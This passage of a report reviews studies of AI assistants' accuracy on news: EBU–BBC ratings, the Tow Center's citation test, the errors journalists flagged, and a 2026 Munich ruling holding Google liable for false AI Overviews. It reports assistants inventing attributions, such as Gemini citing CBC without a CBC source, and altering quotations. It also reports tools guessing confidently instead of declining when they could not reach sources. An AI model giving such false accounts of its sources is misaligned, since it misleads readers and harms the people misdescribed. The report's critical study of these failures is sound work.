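| Factual accuracy, quotations aside | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Quotations, where the answer had any | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% |

With quotations included, 20% of answers had a significant accuracy issue, and the four assistants were within a few points of each other.

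Gemini had the fewest factual errors, although its lead over Perplexity is small enough to be chance. It looks far worse than the others in the first row because of its sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and 54% contained an incorrect or uncheckable statement about where the information came from. For example, it introduced an answer about the Los Angeles fires with "according to CBC News", but none of the five sources it listed were from CBC.

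The EBU and BBC suspect this happened because the prompts asked for a particular broadcaster's sources and Gemini followed that request only in its wording. If so, Gemini's rate of sourcing problems would probably be lower for people who just ask their question. Without Gemini, the overall rate falls from 45% to about 34%.

Results also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did badly when the facts of a story had changed. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

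### Comparison with the BBC's first round

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, described in *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025). It used 100 questions and seven criteria, according to Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025). Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its ratings can show a change.

| BBC ratings | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
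|---|---|---|
| Answers rated | 362 | 237 |
| Any significant issue | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The 14-point fall in the overall rate has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 6-point fall for accuracy could be.

However, the BBC's method also changed between the rounds. The first round used ChatGPT's Enterprise version and the paid versions of Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free versions throughout. That should have made the second round's results worse, if anything. But coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned breaking news, which is difficult for assistants. These two changes would affect the results in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

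Accuracy improved for Gemini and Copilot but not for ChatGPT or Perplexity. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, which may be why.

Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Journalists took up to several hours to check one answer, so repeating the research often would require a lot of their time.

### Finding the article a quotation came from

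In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on a narrower task, identifying the source of a news excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes the test. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

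The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and xAI's Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more queries than it answered.

These rates are much higher than the EBU's partly because the researchers graded the article, the publisher and the web address, and one wrong item made an answer at least "partially incorrect". For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 citations led to error pages, so it would have failed most queries even if it had identified every article. Linking to a copy on Yahoo News instead of the original article could also count against a tool.

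Some publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The researchers expected tools to decline to answer when they couldn't reach an article, but most guessed, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Blocking can't fully explain the results. Ten of the publishers, accounting for about 100 excerpts, allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Copilot had access to all 20 publishers and still declined most often.

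The search method probably matters too. A traditional search engine can look for an exact string of words. An AI tool typically writes its own query and retrieves pages on the same subject, which is a poor way to find one particular sentence. Because the researchers chose only excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results, the test shows that the tools failed at something Google could do, but not how much better search engines are in general.

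Identifying a source is also a different skill from answering a reader's question. Suppose five newspapers reported that the Calder Street pool had closed because of a leaking roof. A tool could correctly explain the closure from any of them, but only one is the right answer to "Which article does this sentence come from?" A tool could fail the Tow Center's test completely and still give good answers about the news. It could also find the right article and misreport it, which the test would not detect. The 60% figure is useful to publishers who want credit for their work and to readers tracing a quotation, but it doesn't measure how often news answers are wrong.

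The researchers compared two paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, with cheaper versions. The paid tools gave both more correct and more incorrect answers because they declined fewer questions. OpenAI reported the same pattern for o3. Licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee accuracy either. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner had an agreement with OpenAI.

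Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied to the Tow Center, and neither addressed the findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve citation accuracy and would keep improving its search results. Microsoft said it respected publishers' instructions to crawlers.

### What journalists notice

Many of the problems the EBU and BBC study found in AI assistants' answers would be hard for a claim-by-claim checker to detect. This judgment is based on how such checkers work, since the study didn't run one on those answers.

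In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers are in the source, but the researchers had recorded 219 events and studied only 29 of them. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%, whereas the answer implied 11%. A careful checker could notice that "analysed" was wrong, but one that looked mainly for matching figures would pass the claim.

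Other answers left out information readers needed. When asked about the recovery of a sunken yacht, Copilot didn't mention that a diver's death during the work a month earlier had caused a long delay. Judge models are bad at detecting this kind of omission, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes. Copilot also gave the shortest answers, which probably explains its high rate of context issues.

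An opinion presented as fact can pass a support check because the words are on the cited page. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview in which a Czech politician said so. Similarly, Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without mentioning that it was satire.

A quotation should match its source in wording as well as meaning. The head of a British trade union objected to "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity changed the wording inside the quotation marks to "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation". An entailment checker might well accept this, because the meaning is nearly the same. A developer could find such errors without a journalist by using a simple program to search the cited page for the quoted words, at least when the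 answer and the source are in the same language.

Expert knowledge mattered more for legal and logical distinctions. Gemini wrote that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

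### What the ratings cannot settle

The EBU and BBC don't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets of ratings (the Finnish broadcaster rated answers in two languages). With about 120 answers in each set, chance alone would keep most of the shares between 36% and 54%. The rest of the spread could come from real differences between languages or from some raters being stricter than others. The study wasn't designed to separate these causes, so it is weak evidence that assistants are worse in one country than in another.

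Each broadcaster's project team reviewed the significant issues its journalists had reported and checked that the evidence was clear. This should have removed many false alarms but would have done less to find problems the journalists had missed.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the result. They want AI companies to give them more control over their content, and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI over copyright. The errors are probably real, given the many published examples, but journalists may judge a misused quotation from their own newsroom more severely than an ordinary reader would.

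The EBU–BBC study also has no human baseline. Human news reports contain significant errors too, and rating some of them by the same criteria would have made the 45% figure easier to interpret. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* wrongly reported that ChatGPT had named Francis as pope "several months after his death", when the answer dated from 28 May, five weeks after he died.

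The results cover free products with default settings in mid-2025. Companies have since replaced the models, and ChatGPT's free version had already moved to GPT-5 by the time the study came out. OpenAI's own tests suggest that the move to GPT-5 roughly halved the share of answers with a major error. But a better model won't help much if the assistant doesn't look anything up. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they?*, the Tow Center argues that failing to search for a simple question about current events is a product defect that users can't be expected to anticipate.

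### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The EBU study left out Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, because Google often didn't show them for current news. In *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, Bonk (2026) mentions a later study that found these summaries regularly contain incorrect information and facts that don't appear in the cited sources. One such error led to a court case.

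In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop along with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and linked it to other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and didn't mention the publisher. The error resembles those in biographies where models merged two people with the same name.

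The publisher's lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. A search eight days later still produced similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later versions of the overview included a warning not to confuse the two businesses.

On 28 May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted most of the publisher's request for an interim injunction, a temporary order that doesn't require a full trial. The court prohibited Google from repeating eight of the ten statements that the publisher had challenged, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. A subsidiary of the publisher won a similar order. The case did not concern damages.

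Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, so it didn't have to act until someone told it about an obvious violation of the law. It also pointed to real complaints from the publisher's customers on review sites. The court held that the overview was Google's own content because Google's AI had written it in its own words and structure and, above all, because it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google therefore couldn't rely on EU law's protection for companies that host other people's content.

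Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI answers blindly. The court replied that the overview made sense by itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. If they had to check every link, the feature would lose much of its value. The court added that Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it. This is essentially a test of faithfulness, which automatic checkers can perform, though imperfectly.

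The ruling leaves open whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains. The court suggested that it might, but didn't have to decide because the publisher had complained. The court also treated the alleged link to the other companies as false because Google hadn't effectively disputed a sworn statement. That is enough for an interim order, but a full trial would require more.

*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reports that Google told the press it invests heavily to ensure that "the vast majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. Even if they are, a low average error rate is no defence under this ruling, which concerns specific false statements about companies. The decision was not yet final in June 2026, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google would appeal.
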